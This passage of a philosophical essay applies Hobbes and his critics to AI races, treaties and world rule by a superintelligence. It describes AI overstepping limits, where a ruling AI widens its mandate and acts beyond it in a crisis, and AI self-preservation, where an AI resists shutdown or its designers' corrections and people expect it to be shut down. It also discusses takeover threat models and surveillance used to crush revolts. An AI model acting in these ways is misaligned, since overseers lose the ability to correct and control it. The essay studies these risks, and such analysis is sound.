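Inspectors cannot determine what a government will want in ten years, and they also make mistakes. If an honest state has a 5% chance each year of appearing to cheat, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. If its rival responds to every alarm by racing, the treaty may collapse even though nobody has cheated. The right response depends on whether the alarm is real, and each state will tend to judge this in its own favor.

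One of Hobbes's laws of nature, also in chapter 15, requires people in a dispute to accept an arbitrator's judgment, since nobody is fit to judge their own case. States could agree on an arbitrator for disputed inspections. Hobbes would object that in a state of war, a losing party that suspects the others has no reason to obey the ruling. That objection is serious in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game both sides want the treaty to survive, so a credible ruling that nobody cheated may be all they need.

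### Founding a sovereign by agreement

A sovereign could enforce restraint where trust and inspections fail, but states would first have to create one. *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* (1981) treats keeping an agreement to obey a sovereign as itself a prisoner's dilemma, because each person would like to stay free while the others submit. Crisis Magazine's *Case Against World Government* makes a similar point about states, nearly all of which would have to hand over their forces at the same time despite their distrust. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Niebuhr and Morgenthau could not say how the United States and the Soviet Union would ever agree to a world state.

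Anyone who wants states to found a sovereign by agreement faces a dilemma. States that trust one another enough to do it may be able to keep an AI treaty without a sovereign, and states that lack that trust can't found one.

Founding a sovereign probably requires more trust than keeping a treaty. A state betrayed under an AI treaty falls behind but still has its army, while a state that gives up its army may lose everything if its rival keeps one. In the higher-risk version of the invented race, suppose the betrayed state loses 60 instead of 35 and nothing else changes. It would then have to be about 86% sure that its rival would cooperate before handing over its forces, compared with 50% for a treaty.

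Eggers replies on Hobbes's behalf that Hobbes only had to show people who already had a government why they should obey it. If the state of nature were inescapable, these people would have even more reason not to fall into it. But, like Williams's reading of the founding contract, this reply doesn't help states, which have no global sovereign yet.

Another reply is that founding a government may be easier than keeping promises. Kavka describes a two-stage coordination game in which rational people could set up a sovereign. The general idea is that people obey a ruler partly because they expect others to. Once enough people obey, the ruler is strong enough to force the rest to, and obeying becomes the safer choice. This could work among people who are roughly equal, but a state with its own nuclear weapons can hold out even if all the others have joined.

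States might also hand over power in stages, starting with inspections, then joint control of the largest data centers, and finally control of parts of their armed forces. Betrayal at an early stage would do little harm, and success would help states trust each other at the next. Each state could make its own step conditional on the others' steps, as in Hobbes's contract. But if the early stages work well, states may decide that they have enough protection and stop there.

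The best reply is that states could trust one another enough to found a sovereign and still need it later, because trust may not last. Two governments that get along, or that have just been frightened by a serious accident, could found a sovereign during a brief period of goodwill. A treaty would have to survive every later government. If each year carries an independent 5% chance that one side will abandon the treaty, the chance that it lasts 20 years is only about 36%.

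This reply shows a gap in the dilemma, but states could still found a sovereign by agreement only in unusual circumstances. They would need to trust one another deeply at the right moment and give up their weapons before that trust faded. They would also have to trust the sovereign for much longer than they trusted one another, whereas a conqueror would need neither kind of trust.

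## World rule by conquest rather than by agreement

Hobbes held that a conqueror whom the defeated accept has the same rights as a ruler chosen by contract. If he is right, the Hobbesian case does not fail just because states cannot agree to create a global sovereign, since advanced AI might let someone take over the world instead.

### Why a promise made from fear binds

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a promise made out of fear can still be binding. If a person promises an enemy a ransom in return for his life, one side receives life and the other is to receive money. This is an exchange like any other, and no law in the state of nature forbids it. Hobbes's general rule is that people may lawfully promise, out of fear, anything they may lawfully do without a promise, and they must then keep their word. A weak prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one has to keep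 it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Even someone who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law cancels the debt.

Hobbes says that any reasonable suspicion makes a covenant void in the state of nature, but he says this only about covenants in which neither side has yet done its part. It therefore doesn't contradict his claim that a promise to obey a conqueror is binding. Suppose Owen captures Ruth and lets her go in return for her promise to obey him. He has already spared her, so she can't refuse to obey on the ground that he might not. Conquest thus partly avoids the problem of who goes first, which ruins agreements between equals. The problem remains in part because Ruth still has to rely on Owen to protect her in the years that follow.

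In chapter 20, Hobbes imagines a king whom one nation chose and another accepted after losing a war. If the king demanded more from the second nation because he had conquered it, he would show "ignorance of the rights of sovereignty," since his power over both is absolute. By the same reasoning, a world ruler who gained some states by treaty and others by force would have equal rights over all of them, so the states that signed the treaty could not hold the ruler to better terms.

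For Hobbes, a conqueror's right to rule does not depend on having a good cause. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Leviathan*, he criticizes rulers who defend the wars that brought them to power, because doing so also justifies every later rebel who wins. If the English owed obedience to their kings only because William the Conqueror had fought for a good cause, he writes, perhaps nobody in the world would owe obedience to a sovereign.

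### Whether Hobbes leaves any reason to resist

Bull concludes that Hobbes gives us no good reason to resist a world government established by conquest. If "some new Alexander" were close to ruling the world, and other governments could no longer protect anyone, a follower of Hobbes would seem bound to submit. Hobbes's theory provides none of the grounds on which writers and statesmen have usually justified resistance to a dominant power: the balance of power, the public law of Europe or the legal right of nations to independence.

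Hobbes considered a similar question in a dialogue about English law. A student asks why people would be worse off under a foreign conqueror if their own king can already take whatever he pleases. A philosopher replies that people should remember the Norman Conquest, when it was a shame to be an Englishman. Bull thinks this is a good answer, but not one that Hobbes could have drawn from *Leviathan*.

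Bull's conclusion applies only after other governments have lost the power to protect people. Until then, Hobbes gives people a reason to resist. In *A Review, and Conclusion* he adds a law of nature that requires people to do what they can in war to protect the authority that protects them in peace. Ordinary subjects may submit to an invader once their means of life are within the enemy's "guards and garrisons." Soldiers may not submit while their own side keeps an army in the field and feeds them. Hobbes says that people who are free to submit may do so if they choose, so "bound to submit" is slightly too strong. Bull could reply that the first law of nature requires people to seek peace wherever they can hope for it.

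According to Brito Vieira, Hobbes dropped this chapter from the Latin edition of *Leviathan*. The link between protection and obedience doesn't depend on the chapter, though, because he also states it in chapter 21.

An AI project with a decisive strategic advantage could make the period of resistance very short. If it could disarm every army at once, every state would lose its power to protect its people. Hobbes says in chapter 20 that a large family counts as a commonwealth only if nobody can subdue it "without the hazard of war." By that test, states that an AI project could disarm without a fight would no longer be commonwealths, and their people could each choose to flee or submit.

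### Consent without an alternative

People who will die if they refuse hardly seem to consent. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) compares an unjust conqueror to a robber who holds a dagger to a man's throat and makes him sign away his estate. The signature gives the robber no title, and Locke thinks the same is true if the robber is a king. Rousseau, in *Of the Social Contract* (1762), objects that giving way to force is an act of necessity, or at most of prudence, and asks how it could be a duty.

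In *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, Luban (2024) argues that Hobbes's account of coercion survives the most common objections. In an interview with Alexander Collin, Luban says Hobbes's position resembles Aristotle's. Aristotle thought we can praise or blame people only for what they do voluntarily, but unlike many people today, he didn't treat free choice as the main test of whether an act is good. Luban also thinks coercion is unavoidable in economic life, in which case a rule that voided every coerced agreement would void far too many.

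Luban makes a good case that the robber's victim acts voluntarily, but Locke can accept this, because his objection is that the robber had no right to make the threat. Hobbes can answer that nothing is unjust where there is no common power. That answer is harder to accept for states today than it was in 1651, because the United Nations Charter forbids conquest, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids any treaty that a state signs under an unlawful threat of force. Hobbes would say that these are only words, since no sovereign enforces them. The underlying dispute is whether states can have binding law before they have a common ruler, which Grotians believe and Hobbes denies.

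Baumgold (2013) notes in *"Trust" in Hobbes's Political Thought* that Hobbes, oddly, seems to let the victor decide whether a captive has consented, since only a captive whom the victor trusts with liberty counts as having made a covenant. Kinch Hoekstra defends Hobbes by appealing to tacit consent, including consent that we attribute to people because their situation requires it. Baumgold thinks trust explains more. The victor trusts the captive not to run away or attack, the captive trusts the victor to provide protection, and each can see whether the other does so. If the regime fails its subjects, they may give their allegiance to another.

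This makes conquest look less like robbery, but it works poorly when one ruler governs the whole world. Someone whose king fails to protect them can turn to another king, but a world ruler's subjects would have nobody to turn to, except perhaps rebels who had not yet won.

The duty to submit is also doubtful when protection is uncertain. Hobbes bases obedience on the power to protect, so the power to harm is not enough. An AI project that could wreck any country's power grid but couldn't stop a rival's missiles would have no claim to anyone's obedience. If two such projects fought for control, people might submit to one and then the other as the fighting moved, and their promises wouldn't establish a sovereign until one project won.

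After a victory, people's safety would still depend on whether the winner could control its AI. Hobbes doesn't say how much doubt about this would release them from their duty to obey. If we apply his rule that only a new danger voids a covenant, doubts they already had when they submitted would not release them, but new evidence that the AI was disobeying the winner might.

### From the first AGI to world rule

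Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project could come to rule the world without setting out to conquer it. Forethought presents the note as work in progress. The argument has four steps:

1. **Control of the first AGI.** A company, country or coalition builds AGI and succeeds in aligning it. The project must decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. The board would then control the AGI and any systems the project built later.
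2. **An intelligence explosion.** If the explosion is large enough, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence.
3. **A decisive strategic advantage.** Unless others act quickly, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. **De facto rule.** What happens next is up to the project. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its AI models, but nobody could make it do so.

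Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but calls the feats in the third step speculative. It also says that progress might instead be slow enough for competitors to catch up, a misaligned AI might take over, or the world might coordinate its response.

How much power the project gains depends on how fast its AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how far it can continue without outside help. Forethought argues that we can't rule out an intelligence explosion that is extreme in all three ways. This is a good reason to prepare for one, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

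The step from superintelligence to bloodless disarmament is the most doubtful, partly because nuclear states have countermeasures and partly because a state will surrender without a fight only if it knows it would lose. Hobbes observes in chapter 14 that people in the state of nature discover who is stronger only in battle. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about the balance of power. A project might have a decisive advantage that nobody else believes in, or wrongly believe it has one.

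Who could block the project depends on who runs it. A private company is the easiest to stop, because its home government is far stronger at the start, can monitor it and can seize control when it becomes too powerful. If a government runs the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make computer chips unless they get access to the model. A coalition of governments would be harder to block, because it would have more military power and fewer outside adversaries, and could include the whole chip supply chain.

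Forethought favors a coalition of democracies, governed at first by an interim agreement. In Hobbes's terms, its rule would be sovereignty by institution for the members and sovereignty by acquisition for everyone else. The design would make it harder for one country to seize control but would leave outsiders with less power to resist.

### Whether rivals would strike first

Outsiders would have reason to act before the project succeeded. Forethought warns that the prospect of a world government makes them more likely to steal the project's models, cut corners on safety in their own projects or launch an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival they feared was about to gain a decisive advantage.

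They also give reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail, since it is unclear whether hackers could destroy a rival's AI program. Missiles could hit data centers, but the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either of them risking nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless.

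However, Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a rival would lose 50 units if the leading project came to rule the world and 100 in a nuclear war. It believes the project will succeed with probability *p* unless somebody stops it. An attack would certainly stop the project but has a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war. The rival's expected loss is 50*p* if it waits and 30 if it attacks, so attacking gives the smaller expected loss if *p* is above 60%.

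If an attack that doesn't start a nuclear war has only an even chance of stopping the project, the expected loss from attacking is 30 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 50*p*, or 30 + 17.5*p*, and the threshold rises to about 92%. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will put *p* far below either figure. A visible intelligence explosion could change their minds within weeks, leaving them little time to think.

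Forethought's remedy is to give countries outside the project major benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. In the example, if these reduced the rival's loss from 50 to 20, an attack would never be worthwhile. But the reassurances are hard to make credible, because a project that expects to become too strong to punish has little to fear from breaking its word. The Foole's case for betrayal is strongest in this situation. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. But rivals would need those commitments before the project had won, and they might not trust an AI that belonged to the other side.

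### An AI in the winner's place

Forethought's route assumes that alignment works. If it doesn't, the winner's own AI may become the ruler. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes this more likely, because it leaves less time for alignment work and because a project that ignores safety may finish first.

Rendall and colleagues criticize Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to race to build superintelligence. He argued that a healthy lead would give it time to make the technology safe, and that it could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. They reply that he seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could either intimidate China into accepting the regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm.

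Aschenbrenner's plan also faces a dilemma. A long lead gives the project time for alignment, but it also gives rivals more time and more reason to attack. If the project hurries to finish before rivals can attack, it loses the time it was supposed to spend making its AI safe.

People and a misaligned AI could fall into the same trap as Ruth and Owen. Rendall and colleagues describe how people might fear that the AI is gaining the upper hand, while the AI might expect them to try to shut it down.

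If a victorious AI spared people and protected them in return for obedience, Hobbes's account of conquest would seem to give it much the same claim to their obedience as a human victor. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that people can't make covenants with animals, because animals don't understand speech and can't accept a promise, but this would not exclude an AI that could do both. An AI that killed everyone would have no subjects, since Hobbes says in *A Review, and Conclusion* that someone whom the victor kills is "overcome, but not conquered."

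### The cost of the transition

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent federation. Its congress would settle their disputes, and its members would jointly make war on any state that defied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the plan as an extension of Hobbes's argument to relations between states.

Rousseau thought the plan for a federation was perfectly rational, and that if the federation existed for a single day, its benefits would make it last forever. But he didn't expect the princes to agree to it. He concluded that only a revolution could create the federation, and that the revolution "would perhaps do more harm in the moment" than the federation would prevent for ages. He left open whether people should hope for such a league or fear it. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI make his worry more serious, because a failed revolution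 could now kill far more people than any war he knew of.

Hobbes's individuals face no comparable loss, because they are already at war. Suppose that without a government Ruth has a 10% chance of being killed each year, and that a local strongman's attempt to take control would carry a 20% chance of getting her killed. That is about the same risk as two more years without a ruler. If the strongman would then keep the peace for decades, she has good reason to hope he succeeds.

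States in an uneasy peace have much more to lose. The table shows how many years of rivalry would carry the same risk of catastrophe as one attempt to take over the world.

| Annual risk of catastrophe under rivalry | Takeover with a 5% risk | Takeover with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 years | 357 years |
| 1% | 5 years | 35 years |
| 10% | 6 months | 3.4 years |

If rivalry carries a 1% risk each year, a violent takeover is as dangerous as 35 years of rivalry. A bloodless takeover of the kind Forethought imagines might compare much better. An AI race that raised the annual risk to 10% would put states in nearly the same position as Ruth, and conquest would be easier to justify.

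Individuals can also reach a common ruler through many small fights. Hobbes calls a large family "a little monarchy," and such a family could subdue its neighbors one by one without endangering everyone else. Nuclear states can't safely test who is stronger this way. Hobbes did not encourage established states to attempt conquest, and in chapter 29 he lists an insatiable appetite for more territory among the diseases of a commonwealth.

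The figures in the table also make conquest look better than it is, since they assume that the attempt succeeds and ends the danger. A failed attempt could leave the survivors with the same rivalry and even less reason to trust one another. The people deciding whether to make the attempt would also expect to rule, which would give them a motive to underestimate the risk.

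## Whether the sovereign would become the greatest threat

A successful takeover or treaty would end the rivalry between states but leave everyone on Earth at the mercy of one ruler. John Locke thought it foolish to seek safety by submitting to an absolute monarch. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he compares people who escape the state of nature this way to people who guard against polecats and foxes but "are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions."

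### The objection in Locke and Kant

Locke argues that people leave the state of nature to gain a judge who can settle their disputes. An absolute monarch can settle a dispute between Ruth and Owen, but neither of them can appeal to anyone in a dispute with the monarch. Locke concludes that the monarch is still in a state of nature with both of them. He thinks they are worse off than before, because they have given up the right to judge and defend their own case while the monarch has gained an army. To Locke, the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much more dangerous than that of 100,000 separate men. He also doubts that power improves anyone's character, and writes that someone who would have been insolent in the woods of America would probably be no better on a throne.

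This objection uses Hobbes's own reasoning against his conclusion. If Ruth has good reason to fear Owen, who is her equal and means her no harm, she has more reason to fear a ruler who is far stronger and whose intentions are no clearer to her.

Immanuel Kant applied the objection to the whole world. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred a federation of free states to a "universal monarchy," though his ultimate ideal was a world republic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that a universal monarchy would be both too powerful and too weak. He argued that laws lose their force as a government spreads over a larger area, so a "soulless despotism" would crush people's better qualities and then collapse into anarchy.

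Kant predicted that a global sovereign would become despotic and then collapse. For a follower of Hobbes, the collapse is the more damaging part of this prediction, because people would have given up their freedom without getting lasting peace. Advanced AI makes collapse less likely, because distance matters little to a ruler whose AI can read every local report and watch every district. But this also makes the despotism harder to escape, because the regime is less likely to fall on its own.

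### Hobbes's replies and Olson's bandit

At the end of chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers the objection that subjects must be miserable if they are exposed to the passions of a ruler with unlimited power. He replies that human life always has some inconvenience, and that civil war is far worse. He also thinks people exaggerate their grievances. He compares their passions and self-love to magnifying glasses that make every small tax look like an outrage, and says they lack the telescope that would show them the disasters the tax prevents.

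Hobbes's most interesting reply is that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because their own strength and glory consist in their subjects' "vigour." If rulers demand a lot, he argues, it is because subjects are reluctant to pay for their own defense. In chapter 19, he adds that no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight their enemies. Hobbes admits that a monarch may take everything a subject owns to enrich a favorite, and calls this a great and inevitable inconvenience, but he thinks an assembly could do the same.

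The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument in 1993, and *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies it to AI. Olson compared a bandit who robs a place and moves on with one who settles there and rules it. The settled bandit has an "encompassing interest" in the population because he will take a share of whatever it produces.

Suppose the people of a valley produce 100 a year if nobody taxes them, and 1 less for each percentage point of tax. A bandit passing through takes everything he finds. A settled ruler who demands 90% gets only 9 a year, because people produce just 10. Even if he cares about no one in the valley, he will tax them at 50%, because they then produce 50 and he gets 25, the most he can get. He will also pay for a road if it adds more than twice its cost to what people produce, since he gets half the increase.

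Locke was not impressed by this kind of protection. He wrote that absolute monarchs stop their subjects from harming one another, just as any owner keeps the animals that work for his profit from hurting one another. The comparison suggests that the protection might end when the sovereign no longer needs its subjects' work. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after farmers had bought tractors.

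### What a world ruler with advanced AI would no longer need

In their replies, Hobbes and Olson assume that rulers need their subjects, fear them or have to compete for them. Ruling the whole world removes some of these restraints, and advanced AI could remove most of the others.

A human tyrant needs soldiers and officials to police a country. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Suppose any participant in a massacre could stop it by refusing, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. If the massacre needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If machines replace all but 10 of them, the chance rises to about 90%.

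The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* imagines that the head of a military research agency's superintelligence project decides to seize power. The president could send the army, but the AI would defeat it, and Congress could do even less. The essay argues that aligning the AI wouldn't prevent this, because the problem is what its controller wants. A commenter replies that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't establish stable governments there. The commenter also expects insiders to defect, and points out that data centers depend on their host country for energy and workers.

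These are good reasons to expect a new ruler to need human help at first. They weaken as robots learn to run power plants and repair data centers. People would have the most bargaining power right after a takeover, when they might also be the most frightened.

A world ruler would have no foreign enemies, which removes Hobbes's main excuse for heavy taxes but also one of his reasons for thinking that rulers need vigorous subjects. Advanced AI could remove the economic reason as well. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence between workers and the owners of capital. The size of a country's population would no longer determine how much it could produce or how well it could fight. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for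 people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility rather than a forecast.

Oil is a rough comparison, because it gives rulers an income that depends little on most people's work. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family has grown rich from oil since the 1990s, while much of the population has stayed poor. Norway spread its oil wealth widely, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and an unchecked sovereign would not have to answer to voters.

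**Fear of revolt.** Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest also applies to kings, who can be poisoned or attacked in their sleep. Rulers often make concessions because they fear their people. According to Carvalho, advanced economies built welfare states after industrialization to stave off socialist revolutions. A ruler with AI could detect most plots early through the kind of universal surveillance that Bostrom thinks the world could afford. It could then put down the remaining revolts with machines that never change sides. Rebels against a world ruler would also have no foreign government to arm or shelter them. If the ruler were an AI with copies in many places, rebels could not remove it by assassination.

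Under a global sovereign, people would have no other state to flee to or to compare with their own. Millions of people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Rulers can respond to such losses by treating people better or by locking them in, but a world ruler would not need to do either, because people would have nowhere else to go. Rival states also show people how else they could live, as West German television did for many East Germans. Even a well-meaning ruler would be worse off without other states, because comparing results with other countries is one of the best ways to discover that a policy has failed.

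**The ruler's death.** Hobbes fears that when a ruler dies without a known successor, people will fall back into war, so he wants rules of succession to give the state an "artificial eternity." But a ruler's death can also benefit his subjects. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet government announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An AI that never died would spare people wars of succession, but if it were a tyrant, they could not hope to outlive it. Its long life might also make it more patient, since in Olson's argument a ruler who expects to be gone next year has little reason to leave anything for later.

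None of this gives a ruler a motive to harm anyone, and a ruler who doesn't need people can still be kind to them. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, the ruler could give every person the equivalent of today's average income for 1% of what the world produced. A human ruler with ordinary sympathies might well do so. But people would then depend on the ruler's character, which is less reliable than the self-interest that gave Hobbes's sovereign a reason to keep them strong. Katzke and Futerman add that a race pushes states to develop superintelligence quickly and in secret, so the public would have little say over who ended up in charge.

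### When a ruling AI would not take everything

The ruler might be an AI, either because people chose it, as Torres proposes, or because it took control. A misaligned AI might lack even ordinary sympathies. Thompson argues that it could still have reasons to leave people alive and fairly productive.

In Thompson's model, an AI wants something that has nothing to do with human welfare, such as making as many paper clips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it looks for the cheapest way to get it. The model considers four situations:

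- **People can punish the AI.** It trades for the zinc if people would find punishing theft less costly than putting up with it. Otherwise it steals.
- **Several equally strong AIs rule different areas.** If people can move, a patient AI takes only some of their zinc so that they will stay.
- **One AI rules everyone.** If it is patient, it taxes people instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything will produce less afterward.
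- **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** People produce just enough to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient. If the AI were an unchecked world sovereign, people could neither punish it nor leave, so only its patience would protect them from that outcome.

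The case of a single ruling AI is Olson's argument in mathematical form. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year from taxing people. Let *δ* be how much it values a unit of zinc next year compared with one today. Taxing people forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good if

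*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes people as long as it values next year's zinc at 78% or more of this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. Hobbes would doubt that an unchecked ruler can bind itself, because nobody could hold it to the promise.

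The result depends on *T* being larger than *s*, which means that people who keep part of their zinc are worth more to the AI each year than people who have lost everything. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. An AI that was better than people at everything might still leave mining to them, because its computing power would have more valuable uses.

But comparative advantage only shows that trade can benefit both sides, given what each already owns, not that people's work is worth more to the AI than the land, energy and materials they use. Suppose the AI could seize the mines and get 40 a year by running them with robots. Then *s* is 40, which is more than the 30 it gets from taxes, so taking everything is better for the AI however patient it is.

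Patience could even make the AI more dangerous. Suppose replacing people with robots costs 200 today and raises the AI's income from 30 to 40 in every later year. If we ignore anything it seizes along the way, the investment pays off only if *δ* is above about 95%, so only a very patient AI would replace the people.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. Such an AI would have little reason to steal, but it might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. This would require them to own something the AI wanted and couldn't take. An AI that didn't need human workers might still want the land people live on.

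People would also need the freedom to stop working. When the AI has one chance to take their zinc, they refuse to produce a surplus until it pays them. Thompson describes this as worse for people than being taxed, but in the model they get the full benefit of trade if the AI pays, which is better than paying tax for nothing. They do so well because the AI in the model cannot force them to work.

Thompson discusses slavery in the conclusion. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this let it extract more from them over the long term, and it would avoid cruelty that reduced their output. But many sugar planters in the Caribbean worked enslaved people to death because they could buy more captives cheaply. Cheap robots could give an AI a similar reason to treat people as replaceable.

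Having several AI rulers might not help either. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how European states divided Africa by negotiating among themselves, with little regard for local societies. Although these states were rivals, they did not compete for African subjects by offering better terms. Thompson acknowledges that AIs might collude, in which case people would in effect face a single ruler.

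The model shows that a misaligned and overwhelmingly strong AI would not necessarily destroy people, because the outcome also depends on what people can produce. Its optimistic conclusion is most plausible while the AI still depends on mines, factories and power stations run by people. If the AI could later replace these with its own, people would need some other protection.

### Whether a kind master is still a master

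An aligned AI would care about people even if they produced nothing. Supporters of a global sovereign might see it as the best candidate, since it could keep the peace without exploiting anyone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that rule by such an AI would still be a bad outcome, because people would become its pets.

Sparrow relies on the idea of *non-domination*, which is freedom from anyone's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that its modern supporters developed the idea in response to Isaiah Berlin, who divided conceptions of freedom into positive and negative liberty. Negative liberty is the absence of interference, so a slave whose master leaves him alone has a great deal of it. People who value non-domination say he is still unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go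 wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

Not all interference counts as domination. Pettit thinks citizens can live under laws and remain free if they control how the government uses its power. Sparrow argues that their ultimate control is the ability to overthrow the government, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. It might ask people what they wanted and then do it, but they would still depend on it to keep asking.

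Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who, as many philosophers imagine him, could interfere in people's lives at will and could not be removed from power. If domination is always bad, people should hope that God does not exist, however good he would be. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject part of the argument.

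Luck rejects the idea that people should want to be completely free. In Luck's example, a friendly AI helps humanity develop technologies that make people rich, decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten their way of life. If the AI cannot act against human wishes, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If it can, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates people. On this view, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as possible while still allowing a good ruler to intervene when that is right. Luck compares such a ruler to parents, who have power that their children cannot control.

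The example makes a good case for a power that can prevent atrocities, but a much weaker one for a sovereign that also controls property, courts and what people may publish. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up, and other adults can step in if a parent is cruel. Luck acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect and is not arguing that adults need a guardian.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. The lack of understanding matters because Luck's case applies only to an AI that interferes for the right reasons. People can define God as perfectly good, but they would have to find out whether an AI was. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

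The sovereign's designers might try to make it respect freedom. *By Strong Default* considers an AI that protects liberal democracy and refuses any order to violate people's rights, even from its owners. To be reliable, such an AI would have to resist attempts to change this part of its goals, including its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in specifying what it should protect.

Hobbes would reject non-domination as a standard. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he notes that the city of Lucca had *libertas* written on its turrets, and says nobody could infer from this that a citizen there was freer from the state's demands than a subject in Constantinople. He could also fairly reply, on Sparrow's terms, that people within range of a foreign country's missiles are already at the mercy of leaders they didn't choose and can't remove. Non-domination therefore counts against unrestrained rivalry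 as well as an unchecked sovereign. But people can try to change their relations with a rival through alliances, treaties or weapons of their own, while a superintelligent sovereign could block every such attempt.

### Ruling people who cannot follow the reasons

Existing ways of judging a government may not work at all if the ruler is far more intelligent than its subjects. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability," a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Citizens are supposed to assess a government's reasons, notice when it abuses its power and compare its record with what others might have done. They can do this with human officials, even very clever ones.

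Rost tests the assumption on an AI with much less power than Hobbes's sovereign. It has authority over one limited area, such as monitoring a treaty, and national and local governments keep all their other powers. People can override or dissolve the arrangement, and it ends unless they regularly renew it. The case explicitly excludes world government. It also assumes that the AI is aligned enough to try to do its job. Rost judges this arrangement on six dimensions, using human institutions for comparison:

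| Dimension | Human comparison | Problem with a superintelligence | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy:** people can assess the reasons for decisions | A court that used a secret algorithm in sentencing | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding | Structural, needs new theory |
| **Non-domination:** people can contest decisions | The European Commission, which other EU bodies can check | It could defeat any challenge | Structural, needs new theory |
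| **Subsidiarity:** it acts only where lower levels cannot | National parliaments' right to object to EU proposals | It does nearly everything better, so its role keeps growing | Structural, better design may help |
| **Resilience:** society copes if it fails | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Everything depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |
| **Accountability:** others can question and punish it | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its explanations | Depends on technical progress |
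| **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | It has to accept limits it could escape | Depends on technical progress |

The Roman comparison shows how much these limits depend on a ruler's equals. Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months. The Senate called on Cincinnatus in 458 BC, and he ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the system worked because dictators belonged to a community that expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. A superintelligence would have no such peers among humans.

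Several safeguards could also fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still check whether it has met its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. Each safeguard makes up for weaknesses in the others. With a superintelligence, transparency, questioning and punishment all depend on people's ability to evaluate what it is doing, and Rost argues that all three weaken at once if people can't.

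A limited authority might also become a general one without breaking any rules. Rost describes how legislatures could keep giving the AI new tasks because it had done well at the old ones. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterward. Since most political problems overlap, it could always find a reason to get involved in another area. Each step might be democratic, but elected governments would end up with little to decide.

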